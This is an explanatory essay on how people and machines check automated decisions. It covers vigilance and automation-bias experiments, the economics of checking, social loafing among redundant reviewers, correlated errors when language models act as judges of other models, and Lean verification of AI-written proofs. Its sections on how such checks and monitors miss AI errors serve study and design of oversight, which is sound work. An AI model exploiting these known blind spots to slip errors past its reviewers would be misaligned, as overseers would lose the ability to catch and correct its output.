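The value of a check falls by a factor of 66 between the first row and the last. Rarity alone accounts for a factor of 50, and the extra misses account for a further factor of about 1.3. The prevalence effect is much smaller than the effect of rarity itself, but it can decide whether a check is worth paying for when its value is close to its cost. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, a check would be worth $2.33 if the checker still missed only 7 per cent of errors, and $1.75 if the checker missed 30 per cent. The cost of a check lies between these values, so the office should keep the first checker and stop paying for the second. If the second also overturns fewer correct decisions, as people tend to when errors are rare, the gap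 narrows and may even reverse.

Naito argues that more accurate AI may not make supervision easier. In Naito's model, reviewers' workload is the number of outputs multiplied by the time each takes to review. Greater accuracy doesn't automatically reduce either, because better AI encourages people to produce more, and a reviewer still has to work out what kind of statement each passage makes and act on whatever they accept.

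The cost per error caught rises, as the last column shows, and total cost can rise too. If an office's error rate halves from 1 to 0.5 per cent while its volume doubles from 10,000 to 20,000 outputs a day, it still produces 100 errors a day. If checkers still miss 30 per cent of them, they catch 70 a day, as before, but checking every output costs $40,000 a day instead of $20,000.

Naito gives no measurements showing that each item takes longer to check when the software is more accurate, and calls the model uncalibrated. The argument also applies only to places such as patent offices and courts, where anyone can submit material and somebody must take responsibility for every item. An insurer that is free to choose can check fewer decisions as its software improves.

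Selective checking counteracts both causes of the decline. In the earlier example, 0.25 per cent of the 10,000 decisions were wrong, compared with 4 per cent of the flagged ones. A reviewer who sees only flagged cases therefore sees an error once in 25 cases instead of once in 400. If the laboratory results hold in practice, the reviewer will also miss a smaller share of the errors they see.

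## Experiments on people monitoring automated systems

People who supervise software usually have other work to do at the same time. A pilot watches the automated systems while flying and talking on the radio, and a claims reviewer may have calls to answer between files. Most experiments on rare faults gave people only one thing to watch, but in the early 1990s Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues at the Catholic University of America in Washington gave people three things to watch.

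### Three tasks at once

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a simple flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They followed a moving target with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks to keep the main ones at the right level. Software spotted and corrected faults on a set of gauges, and the participants had to step in whenever it missed one.

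The software missed faults at a steady rate for some participants, while for the others its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. People caught 33 per cent of the faults the software missed when its reliability was steady and 82 per cent when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, describes the set-up in more detail for 24 adults who did the same three tasks. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. The more reliable software caught 14 of them and the less reliable caught nine. If neither the software nor the person caught a fault, it disappeared after ten seconds.

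The experimenters told everyone that the software was imperfect, but also told them to concentrate on tracking and fuel. A person who seldom looked at the gauges was therefore partly following instructions, and Moray and Inagaki would hesitate to call that complacency. But the people whose software varied caught most of the failures without doing significantly worse at the other tasks, so the rest could probably have done so too. (The groups were small enough that a modest cost might not have shown up.)

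The rarity of faults does not seem to explain the misses either. Among people with steady software, those who had seven faults to catch in each block did no better than those who had two, although each subgroup had only about six people. When the experimenters switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, people who had worked with steady software improved but never caught up with the others.

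An organisation cares most about how many faults get past both the software and the person. At the 1993 detection rates, about 8 per cent would get past both with the better steady software, and 29 per cent with the worse one. Only 5 per cent would get past both with the varying software, even though it catches fewer faults by itself than the better steady software. Making software erratic would still be a mistake, because steady software that caught more than about 92 per cent of faults would let fewer through than the varying kind, even if its supervisor still caught only a third of the rest.

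### Why people miss the failures

When the gauges were the only task, people caught nearly every failure, whether or not reliability varied. If idleness had caused the misses, people should have missed the most failures in this condition, because they had nothing else to do. More likely, people whose software had constant reliability shifted their attention to the tasks they still had to do themselves.

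Failures in these experiments were far more common than in most real systems, so Robert Molloy and Parasuraman ran a version in 1996 in which the automation failed only once. Most participants noticed the failure when they had only the gauges to watch, but about half did when they had other tasks as well. They were less likely to notice it late in a session than early on.

Professionals make the same mistake. Parasuraman's group got similar results with pilots. In 2005, Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman asked experienced air traffic controllers to use a program to help them look for aircraft on conflicting paths. When the program missed a conflict, the controllers detected it less often than when they worked without the program. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that simple practice does not overcome the problem.

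In 1997, Duley and colleagues superimposed the gauges on the tracking display so that people would not have to look away to check them. People still missed failures of steadily reliable automation, possibly because their attention was on the tracking even when their eyes were on the gauges. Reviewers in a claims office could likewise keep missing errors after the evidence is added to their main screen.

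Setting aside time only for checking seems more promising, although it does not solve the problem completely. Mackworth's observers had a single task and still missed more signals after half an hour. But their signals were brief jumps of a pointer, whereas a simulator fault stayed on the gauge for ten seconds and another soon followed. Like the people watching the gauges, reviewers of very accurate software have time to examine each case, but the software's errors may be even rarer than Mackworth's signals.

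### Following a wrong instruction

Some automated aids also recommend actions. Automation bias occurs when people use such a recommendation instead of looking for information themselves. It leads to omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the aid gave no warning, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it.

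Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist who worked with NASA, studied commission errors with simulated engine fires. In a small 1992 study, crews had to decide which of two engines to shut down. Three-quarters of the crews with an electronic checklist that sensed the state of the aircraft shut down the wrong one, compared with a quarter of the crews with a paper checklist. In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots a false message that an engine was on fire. Every pilot who received it shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed no fire. Many later remembered signs of fire that had not been there.

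These studies concentrate on the moments when the aids were wrong, so they give little evidence of whether the aids did more good than harm. Linda Skitka measured both the good and the harm in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students did a simulated flying task with 100 events that needed a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced the events, but it missed six and gave a wrong instruction at another six. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that their instruments were always right.

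| Type of event | Number | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid was silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid was wrong | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on the events where it worked and about six fewer on the 12 events where it failed. It was worth having unless a mistake on one of those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the others. But a student who always followed the aid would have got 88 events right, so the students' own vigilance added less than one correct response in 100.

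The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82 per cent when it was 94, yet they still followed it about two-thirds of the time when their instruments contradicted it. Finding healthy scepticism in a survey of an office's reviewers would therefore be poor evidence that they were checking. Asking them about responsibility might be more informative, since students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the events made more errors of both kinds.

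### Aids that are right less than about 70 per cent of the time

If an aid is unreliable enough, people do worse with it than without it. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated how reliable an aid must be to help, using 35 results from 20 studies of aids that detect or diagnose something. On average, the benefit disappeared when the aid was right about 70 per cent of the time. Below that level, people would have done better to ignore the aid, but many kept using it. Reliability mattered more when people were busy, presumably because they relied on the aid more.

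The 70 per cent figure is approximate because Wickens and Dixon got it by fitting a line to scattered results, so individual aids can help below it or harm above it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit warnings, puts the threshold at around 75 per cent. Whether an aid helps also depends on how well people do the task alone. An aid that is right 65 per cent of the time could still help somebody who would otherwise be guessing.

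An accuracy percentage can also mislead when errors are rare. If 1 per cent of an office's decisions are wrong, a program that approves every decision is right 99 per cent of the time but catches no errors. Sensitivity, or d′, is a better measure because it does not depend on how common errors are. The study of cockpit warnings gives a threshold d′ of 1.35. The luggage-screening aid in *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability*, a 2003 experiment, had a d′ of about 2. It flagged 90 per cent of the bags it should have flagged and 25 per cent of the others. The same aid would be right 83 per cent of the time if half the bags contained a target, and 75 per cent of the time if one in 100 did.

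The threshold also shouldn't apply to flags that only tell a reviewer where to look. In the earlier example of selective checking, 96 per cent of the flagged decisions were correct, and reading them all was still worthwhile. A flag like that does harm only if reviewers treat it as proof that a decision is wrong, or treat the absence of a flag as proof that a decision is right.

### Evidence that people check too much

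People also give good aids too little weight. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants decided whether a signal was present with help from an aid that had a d′ of 3 and displayed its level of certainty. They used the aid so inefficiently that their results came close to those of the worst model the researchers used for comparison. Pairs of people worked together much more efficiently than a person and the aid did.

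An invented example shows how much accuracy this can lose. Suppose a person with a d′ of 2 is right 84 per cent of the time working alone, and an aid with a d′ of 3 is right 93 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the best possible combination of the two is right 96 per cent of the time. If the person instead settles every disagreement with the aid by tossing a coin, they are right 89 per cent of the time. An office that compared its staff with and without the aid would be pleased with the improvement, but it would make fewer wrong decisions by using the aid alone.

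Some groups resist good advice more than others. The luggage-screening aid improved the sensitivity of young adults but not of elderly ones, even though both groups thought it equally reliable. Experts may also resist good advice more than non-experts do. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with members of the public on questions about tutoring, for which an AI suggested answers. When the AI was right but gave no reasons, the tutors answered wrongly 21 per cent of the time and the public 13 per cent. Written reasons from the AI reduced such mistakes.

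If 21 per cent is the tutors' rate of false overturns, it is very high. Even if they caught every AI error, they would improve on the AI's answers only if it was wrong more than 17 per cent of the time, assuming that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. For the public, the threshold would be 12 per cent. An employer who assigns experts to check an accurate system may therefore pay more for worse decisions.

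These experiments measure how much weight people give to an aid, but don't show that people spend too long checking it. Neta Ezer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers came closer to showing this in 2008 by putting explicit costs on errors and on checking. Sixteen younger and 16 older adults did a counting task with an imperfect aid, and could accept its answer or count for themselves. They accepted it less often when errors cost more, as they should have, but overall they relied on it too little. Older participants adjusted less to changes in the costs.

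The abstract also reports that people relied on the aid more when checking was easier. The cost models predict the opposite, and the abstract may be misworded, so other experiments are more reliable evidence of how easier checking affects reliance.

Checking too much and checking too little are not equally expensive. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a theoretical paper on the time that AI saves, proves that in its model a worker who believes errors are rarer will check less. The timing model from the experiments on inspectors can put numbers on this. With the same costs as before ($30 an hour for the reviewer's time and $500 per error) and a true error rate of 1 per cent, reviewers with different beliefs about that rate would do as follows:

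| Reviewer's belief about the error rate | Time per item | Errors left per 10,000 items | Net loss per item from the mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the true rate | 22 seconds | 33 | $1.12 |
| Half the true rate | 54 seconds | 6.7 | $0.05 |
| Correct | 68 seconds | 3.3 | none |
| Twice the true rate | 82 seconds | 1.7 | $0.03 |
| Ten times the true rate | 114 seconds | 0.3 | $0.23 |

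Slightly overrating or underrating the software hardly matters, but a reviewer who greatly overrates it does about five times as much damage as one who underrates it to the same degree. The gap would narrow if long inspections also led reviewers to overturn more correct decisions.

A manager who measures only speed would mistake the most trusting reviewer for the best one, because that reviewer finishes fastest. *Counting the Bandages* cites an experiment in which consultants with access to AI worked faster than a control group but were wrong more often, on a task chosen because the AI did it badly. The paper notes that this does not prove they trusted the AI too much. With little at stake in an experiment, someone who knew the AI's true error rate might also have checked very little.

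### Accountability and training

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 2000 that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Telling reviewers that somebody will examine their accuracy looks like an easy way to reduce these errors.

Making people accountable did not work as well on professionals. Mosier and colleagues also told some of their airline pilots that they would have to account for their performance, and this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, whatever the experimenters had told them. Perhaps airline pilots already feel about as accountable as an experimenter can make them. Or careful people may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable, in which case trying to instil the feeling would achieve little.

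Telling people to check automated systems has often failed to reduce errors. In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka told some that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Neither requiring verification nor displaying the reminder significantly reduced errors. A third version of the training explained what omission and commission errors are and how people come to make them. Students who received it made 2.6 commission errors on average out of a possible six, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. They made just as many omission errors.

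*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* says that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is consistent with this claim if "prevent" means "eliminate", but reducing commission errors by a third could still justify a short lesson.

People may check an automated aid more thoroughly if they have seen it fail than if they have only been told that it can. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey trained engineering students to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. All of the students learned that the aid could be wrong, but only some saw it make mistakes during training. The researchers had worked out in advance which readings a student had to check to verify each diagnosis, so they could measure complacency against a definite standard, as Moray and Inagaki had asked. Students who had seen the aid fail checked more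 of the necessary readings, but not all of them, and some students followed a wrong diagnosis when the aid gave one.

An office could do the same by including wrong outputs in its training cases. The training should show both how the software fails and how often, because a reviewer who sees ten errors in one morning may conclude that errors are common and check too much.

### Making a check cheaper

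In most experiments, people followed an AI's wrong answers at least as often when it explained its answers as when it didn't, though many designers had hoped explanations would help people catch more mistakes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that the explanations in those experiments were not worth reading. If an AI estimates the calories in a meal from a photograph and explains itself by listing the calories in each ingredient, checking the list is about as much work as estimating the total oneself. People then have little reason to do either, so they accept the answer.

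Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea with mazes. A simulated AI, which was sometimes wrong, told people which exit a maze led to. People could accept the answer, solve the maze alone or check the AI's explanation. The researchers varied the difficulty of the maze and of the explanation. In easy mazes, explanations didn't change how often people accepted wrong answers. In harder mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had explanations, because checking an explanation took much less work than solving the maze. They accepted fewer still when the explanations were easier to check.

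In another of their experiments, with 114 people, higher pay for correct answers also reduced wrong acceptances. These results support the idea behind Huang and colleagues' model, that people weigh the effort of checking against its reward. They fit less well with the view that people follow machines out of a bias they cannot control. But a maze has one right answer that anybody can recognise. A claims reviewer who reads a clear explanation of a refusal may still be unable to tell whether the treatment was necessary, so a plausible explanation could make a wrong decision easier to accept.

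Offices can make a check easier without any explanation, for instance by opening the patient's chart at the relevant page. They can also make it harder to skip by using a "cognitive forcing function", which makes people think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by imposing a wait. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, an earlier study found that these functions made people accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. In the break-even formula's terms, they raised both the detection rate and the rate of false overturns, so they are worthwhile only if errors are common or serious enough.

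### Checking the output of language models

Checking takes more effort with language models, because a single answer can contain many claims and a false claim reads much like a true one. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), an interview-style study, one participant reported checking more when a mistake would matter more, when the subject was less familiar and when the answer seemed less logical. Others checked only answers that looked wrong or strange, which would miss plausible errors.

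*The Decision to Verify* (2026) gave people a chatbot and tools for checking its answers, and 87 per cent used at least one tool. Many still relied on the chatbot too much, so the 87 per cent figure alone would have made the problem look nearly solved. Some asked the same chatbot whether its answer was right, which is not an independent check. People also agreed more often with a chatbot that had a warm manner, particularly when it was wrong.

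Forcing functions have had mixed results with language models too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. They generally judged the two clean tasks more accurately than the three with errors. People who worked without a forcing function doubted correct output most often, contrary to the earlier finding about rejecting right answers. But the differences between groups were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't settle whether forcing functions encourage false overturns.

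*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested whether showing people a model's stated uncertainty helps them choose which answers to check. Without that information, people checked correct and incorrect answers about equally often, which is no better than checking at random. Marking the uncertainty of individual words or word fragments did not help. When people saw an uncertainty rating for the whole answer, they reported searching the internet for 51 per cent of wrong answers and 40 per cent of right ones. When they saw ratings for the relations between the facts in an answer, they clicked on links for 20 per cent of wrong answers and 12 per cent of right ones.

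These improvements are real but small. If a fifth of the answers were wrong, a fifth of checks made at random would fall on wrong answers, compared with 24 per cent of searches with the rating of the whole answer and 30 per cent of clicks on links with the rating of relations. The rating of relations prompted few checks, though, so four in five wrong answers got no click. An office that wants selective checking could use the ratings to assign cases to reviewers, instead of showing them to reviewers and letting each decide whether to check.

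## Adding a second checker, human or machine

An office whose reviewers miss too many errors can have a second checker review the same decisions. Suppose two checkers each miss 10 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, meaning that an error the first has missed is no harder for the second to catch than any other error. The second checker then misses a tenth of the tenth that the first let through, so the pair misses only 1 per cent. A third independent checker with the same miss rate would reduce this to 0.1 per cent. Engineers use the same arithmetic when they give an aircraft duplicate parts.

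### What a second check buys

Even independent checkers bring diminishing returns. Suppose software makes 100,000 decisions, 1,000 of them wrong, and each check costs $2. One checker catches 900 errors for $200,000, or about $222 per error. Checking everything again costs another $200,000 and catches 90 of the remaining 100, or about $2,222 per error. If an error costs $1,000, only the first check is worth paying for.

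If either checker can reject a decision, a pair also overturns more correct ones. When each checker wrongly rejects 2 per cent of correct decisions, the pair rejects nearly 4 per cent. If both must agree to reject a decision, they wrongly reject only 0.04 per cent of correct ones, but they catch only 81 per cent of errors, fewer than one checker alone. The office could have a third person settle disagreements, about 4,060 in this example.

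Another option is to give one checker more time. In the search model from the experiments on inspectors, the chance of missing a fault after searching for time t is e^(−t/τ), so doubling the time squares the chance of a miss. One person who takes twice as long therefore does as well as two people working independently. By that model, a second person is worth hiring only if they notice faults that the first would miss even with unlimited time.

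### Shared blind spots and reduced effort

Adding a second checker often catches fewer errors than calculated. Some errors may be invisible to both checkers, for example because a page is missing from the file they both read. Each checker may also take less care because the other is there.

Suppose that nobody can see 5 per cent of the errors, and that each checker misses 10 per cent in all, including those. Each checker finds about 95 per cent of the visible errors, but the pair still misses 5.3 per cent of all errors, compared with 1 per cent if their misses were independent. If there is no blind spot but each checker relaxes and misses 20 per cent, the pair misses 4 per cent. The table gives the results for 1,000 errors and compares each pair with one careful checker who misses 100.

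| | Each checker misses | The pair misses | Cost per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, full effort | 100 | 10 | $2,222 |
| 5% of errors invisible to both | 100 | 53 | $4,222 |
| Reduced effort | 200 | 40 | $3,333 |
| Both problems | 200 | 74 | $7,600 |

More checkers can make up for reduced effort but not for a blind spot they all share. In the second row, a third checker would cost another $200,000 and catch two or three more errors.

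Shared blind spots can also make an office underestimate how many errors there are. If two checkers each find 80 errors, and 64 of these are on both lists, each has found 80 per cent of what the other found, so there are probably about 100 errors in all. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way. But if both checkers find the same 80 errors and neither can see the other 20, the calculation gives a total of 80, and the office wrongly concludes that it has found every error.

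### Experiments on shared responsibility

Psychologists call the drop in effort social loafing. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) reports an experiment at the Technical University of Berlin in which 36 people, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. Participants ordered chemicals, changed coolant and supervised software that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. They could verify each of its 144 diagnoses by opening two readings, which counted as a full cross-check. Some participants believed that a partner at the next workstation was supervising the same software, and that only the team's result would count.

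People who worked alone fully cross-checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, and people who believed they had a partner checked 85. When the researchers combined the records of supposed partners, together each pair had checked 125 different diagnoses, which was not significantly more than the 112 for people working alone. The pair had made 169 full cross-checks to do so.

Cymek and colleagues conclude that social loafing can cancel out the gain from a second person, but their experiment was too small to rule out a modest gain. Because the software never failed, the experiment measured people's effort rather than how many failures they missed. Social loafing could also have a larger effect over a working day, since people with a partner checked slightly less as the session went on, while people working alone checked slightly more.

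In Dietlind Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), which did include failures, people who shared the monitoring and expected only the team to be judged found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone. Their combined results were no better than one person's. Participants who had a partner but expected feedback on their own performance checked about as much as people working alone, and their teams found more failures than one person did. An earlier experiment, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, also found that the prospect of individual feedback reduced loafing. An office that already logs who checked what could give this feedback with little extra work, though it would probably lose the benefit if it promised feedback and never gave it.

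Loafing matters more when errors are easy to find. If two independent checkers each catch 25 per cent fewer errors than they would alone, the pair still catches more than one person working alone, unless that person would catch more than about 89 per cent. So a partner is least useful where one diligent person can catch nearly everything, as in the chemical plant, where anyone who opened both readings could see whether the diagnosis was right.

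### Checking one after the other

In offices, the second check usually happens after the first, as when two nurses calculate a dose in turn or two radiologists read the same scan. The second checker may or may not see the first one's findings.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested both arrangements with simulated mammograms. Participants searched 320 blurred images for a letter E by moving a small window that sharpened the part beneath it. A tenth of the images contained the letter. When neither checker saw the other's marks, they showed no sign of loafing. People working alone found 40 per cent of the targets and pairs found 71 per cent, slightly more than the 64 per cent expected from two independent people with the solo detection rate. Each pair also raised about three false alarms, compared with 1.6 for a person alone.

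Pairs beat the prediction because their members happened to be slightly better individually than the solo group. Two independent people with the members' own detection rates would have found about 73 per cent, slightly more than the pairs did. Random letters in random places should produce few shared blind spots, so pairs would probably do worse on real documents. The pairs also spent about twice as long on each image in total, and no one in the experiment searched alone for that long, so the extra time may explain much of the gain.

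In the other arrangement, the later checker saw the earlier one's marks. Later checkers spent less time on each image but found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. Pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

Other studies that Cymek reviews suggest that people check less carefully when they can see that the earlier checker is good. In two 2022 experiments on chemical quality control, people who received the ratings of a very reliable partner did substantially less checking themselves, although the teams still found more defects than individuals. In a study of document review, people spent less time and missed more errors when they followed a highly reliable reviewer, but not when they followed a poor one. In a third study, some inspectors were told that their colleague was very experienced, but did no worse than the other inspectors. That colleague found only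 66 per cent of the flaws.

People can also miss more defects when they check after a reliable machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had marked the defects it supposedly found. The robot made no mistakes for the first three-quarters of the session, then missed five defects. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. Yet those working after the robot had uncovered almost the whole surface of each board and said they had tried hard.

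The robot and person together still missed fewer than two of the 96 defects, while the robot alone missed five. To keep the later checker alert, an office could hide the earlier findings, but this would lead to more false alarms and some duplicated work.

### Sagan's argument about redundancy

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less safe. Don Norman's essay *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) sets out Sagan's three reasons:

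- One event can defeat every safeguard at once. A DC-10 airliner had several hydraulic lines so that it could survive losing one, but an accident destroyed the part of the fuselage through which they all ran.
- People shirk when others share the job, which is social loafing under another name.
- People take more risks when they think a backup will protect them. A claims reviewer might approve doubtful cases faster, for example, knowing that a colleague will look at them next.

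Norman suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. Over 100 people had reviewed it, and apparently none noticed that its switches were upside-down. But the reviewers may have relied on the same drawings or had no reason to look at the switches, in which case more effort would not have helped.

Sagan illustrated the danger of shirking with a model in which one guard is 75 per cent effective and every added guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of each. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends on this assumption. If each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95, the picture changes:

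| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Multiplied by 0.85 | Multiplied by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn finds the multiplied versions more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and evidently do not expect them to become useless. More guards could even improve each guard's performance. Guards at some US plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and they might stay if there were more of them. Bunn also notes that nobody had published data on how much guards shirked.

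The Berlin experiments have since supplied some evidence. In the 2016 experiment, full cross-checks fell from 78 to 59 per cent of diagnoses, or by about a quarter, when participants thought they had a partner. That is a bigger drop than Sagan assumed for a second person, but the experiment didn't test a third or a sixth, and the drop largely disappeared when participants expected individual feedback. The collapse in the left-hand column therefore remains hypothetical. For most offices, the more practical warning is that a third or fourth signature may add very little.

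### When the second checker is a language model

A program does the same work whether or not another program checks after it, so machine checkers avoid social loafing. But they can still miss the same kinds of errors, as language models often do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. A model that checks answers by comparing them with its own will therefore pass many wrong ones. The study found that models used as judges in this way overstated the accuracy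 of weaker models, so an office that measured its error rate like this would underestimate it.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much a panel of judges is worth. Each judge picked the better of two responses, and the researchers compared the picks with reference labels. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much statistical information as

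n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models, which anyone can download, had an average correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand such judges would be worth fewer than five.

The best models were more accurate but less independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each agreed with the labels 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was right 93 per cent of the time, barely better than one of them alone.

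Errors in the labels may explain part of this. If 4 per cent of the labels were wrong, good judges would all appear to err on those items. That alone would produce a correlation of nearly 0.5 between judges whose real errors were independent and as rare as the label errors. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10 per cent of the labels at random, and the correlation hardly changed. But they report this for the small models, which make so many real errors that the effect of wrong labels would be hard to detect.

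Small models shared few errors with the best ones. The average correlation between the two groups was only 0.07, which might suggest that a small model makes the better second checker. The averages can be used to estimate what each option would find. If two judges are wrong with probabilities m₁ and m₂, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations √(m(1 − m)) of their errors, the chance that both are wrong is m₁m₂ + ρs₁s₂. Suppose the judge to be checked is wrong 8 per cent of the time, and a person settles every dispute between the two. For 1,000 items:

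| Second judge | Disputes | First judge's errors found | First judge's errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another top model, wrong 8% of the time | 65 | 32 | 48 |
| A small model, wrong 34% of the time | 348 | 44 | 36 |

The small model exposes about 11 more errors than the other top model but gives people 283 more disputes to settle. They would find about 14 more errors by using the other top model and reading 283 of the undisputed items at random. So independence is worth little when the second judge is wrong this often. Running a second model will often cost little compared with the human time spent on disputes.

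Using several copies of one model adds even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of a model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a market of those copies was right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a single copy. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. These correlations probably overstate the models' shared blind spots, because forecasters who all sensibly give an event a 70 per cent chance all make the same error when it doesn't happen.

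Some offices might prefer to run a cheap model on everything and pass only doubtful cases to an expensive one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tried this with graders that score work against a set of criteria. Passing cases on helped little, because the language models repeated nearly all the errors that the main cheap model had made confidently.

A second model should help most when it has information that the first lacked, such as a patient's chart, even if the two models are identical. Before an office lets one model approve another's decisions or an agent's actions, it should run both models on a few hundred known errors and count how many get past both. When it compares two systems, it should also count each decision once, however many judges vote on it. In one set of comparisons, each covering 100 items with ten judges, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference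 79 per cent of the time when they treated the votes as 1,000 separate observations, and 52 per cent of the time when they treated each item as one observation.

### Formal proof checking

In mathematics, a program can check every step of an argument. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to verify. It rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow from what came before. The detection rate for faulty steps is almost 1 and each check takes little effort, so checking every step makes sense even when errors are rare.

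Writing the proof in Lean used to be the part that took the most effort, but AI now does most of it. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own papers. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, because researchers cannot personally verify every result they rely on.

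On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal model. About 45 per cent came with Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof.

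None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. That is weak evidence for Lean, because a single sign error caused all three withdrawals and a randomly chosen paper had a 55 per cent chance of having no code. A better reason for confidence is that Lean would have rejected a proof containing that error.

Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but people must still check that the statement means what they intended. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The version in the post allows zero, because Lean counts zero as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement but would reject any attempted proof. A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof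 of it.

The code may also prove less than the paper. Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it had. OpenAI's six papers dated December 4, 2026 are about the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that there are no "exotic" spheres, meaning spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Lean accepted a proof that one such sphere exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the papers also claim more than this proof covers, including that there are infinitely many exotic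 spheres.

Reading the statement can be a large job. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof is famously long. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. Checking the definitions still requires far less reading than checking the proof would.

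Somebody also has to run the code. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. The same author ran out of memory trying to check it, then succeeded on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a false proof through. A second proof checker, written separately by other people, would be a good safeguard, because a false proof would pass only if both programs had a fault that let it through.

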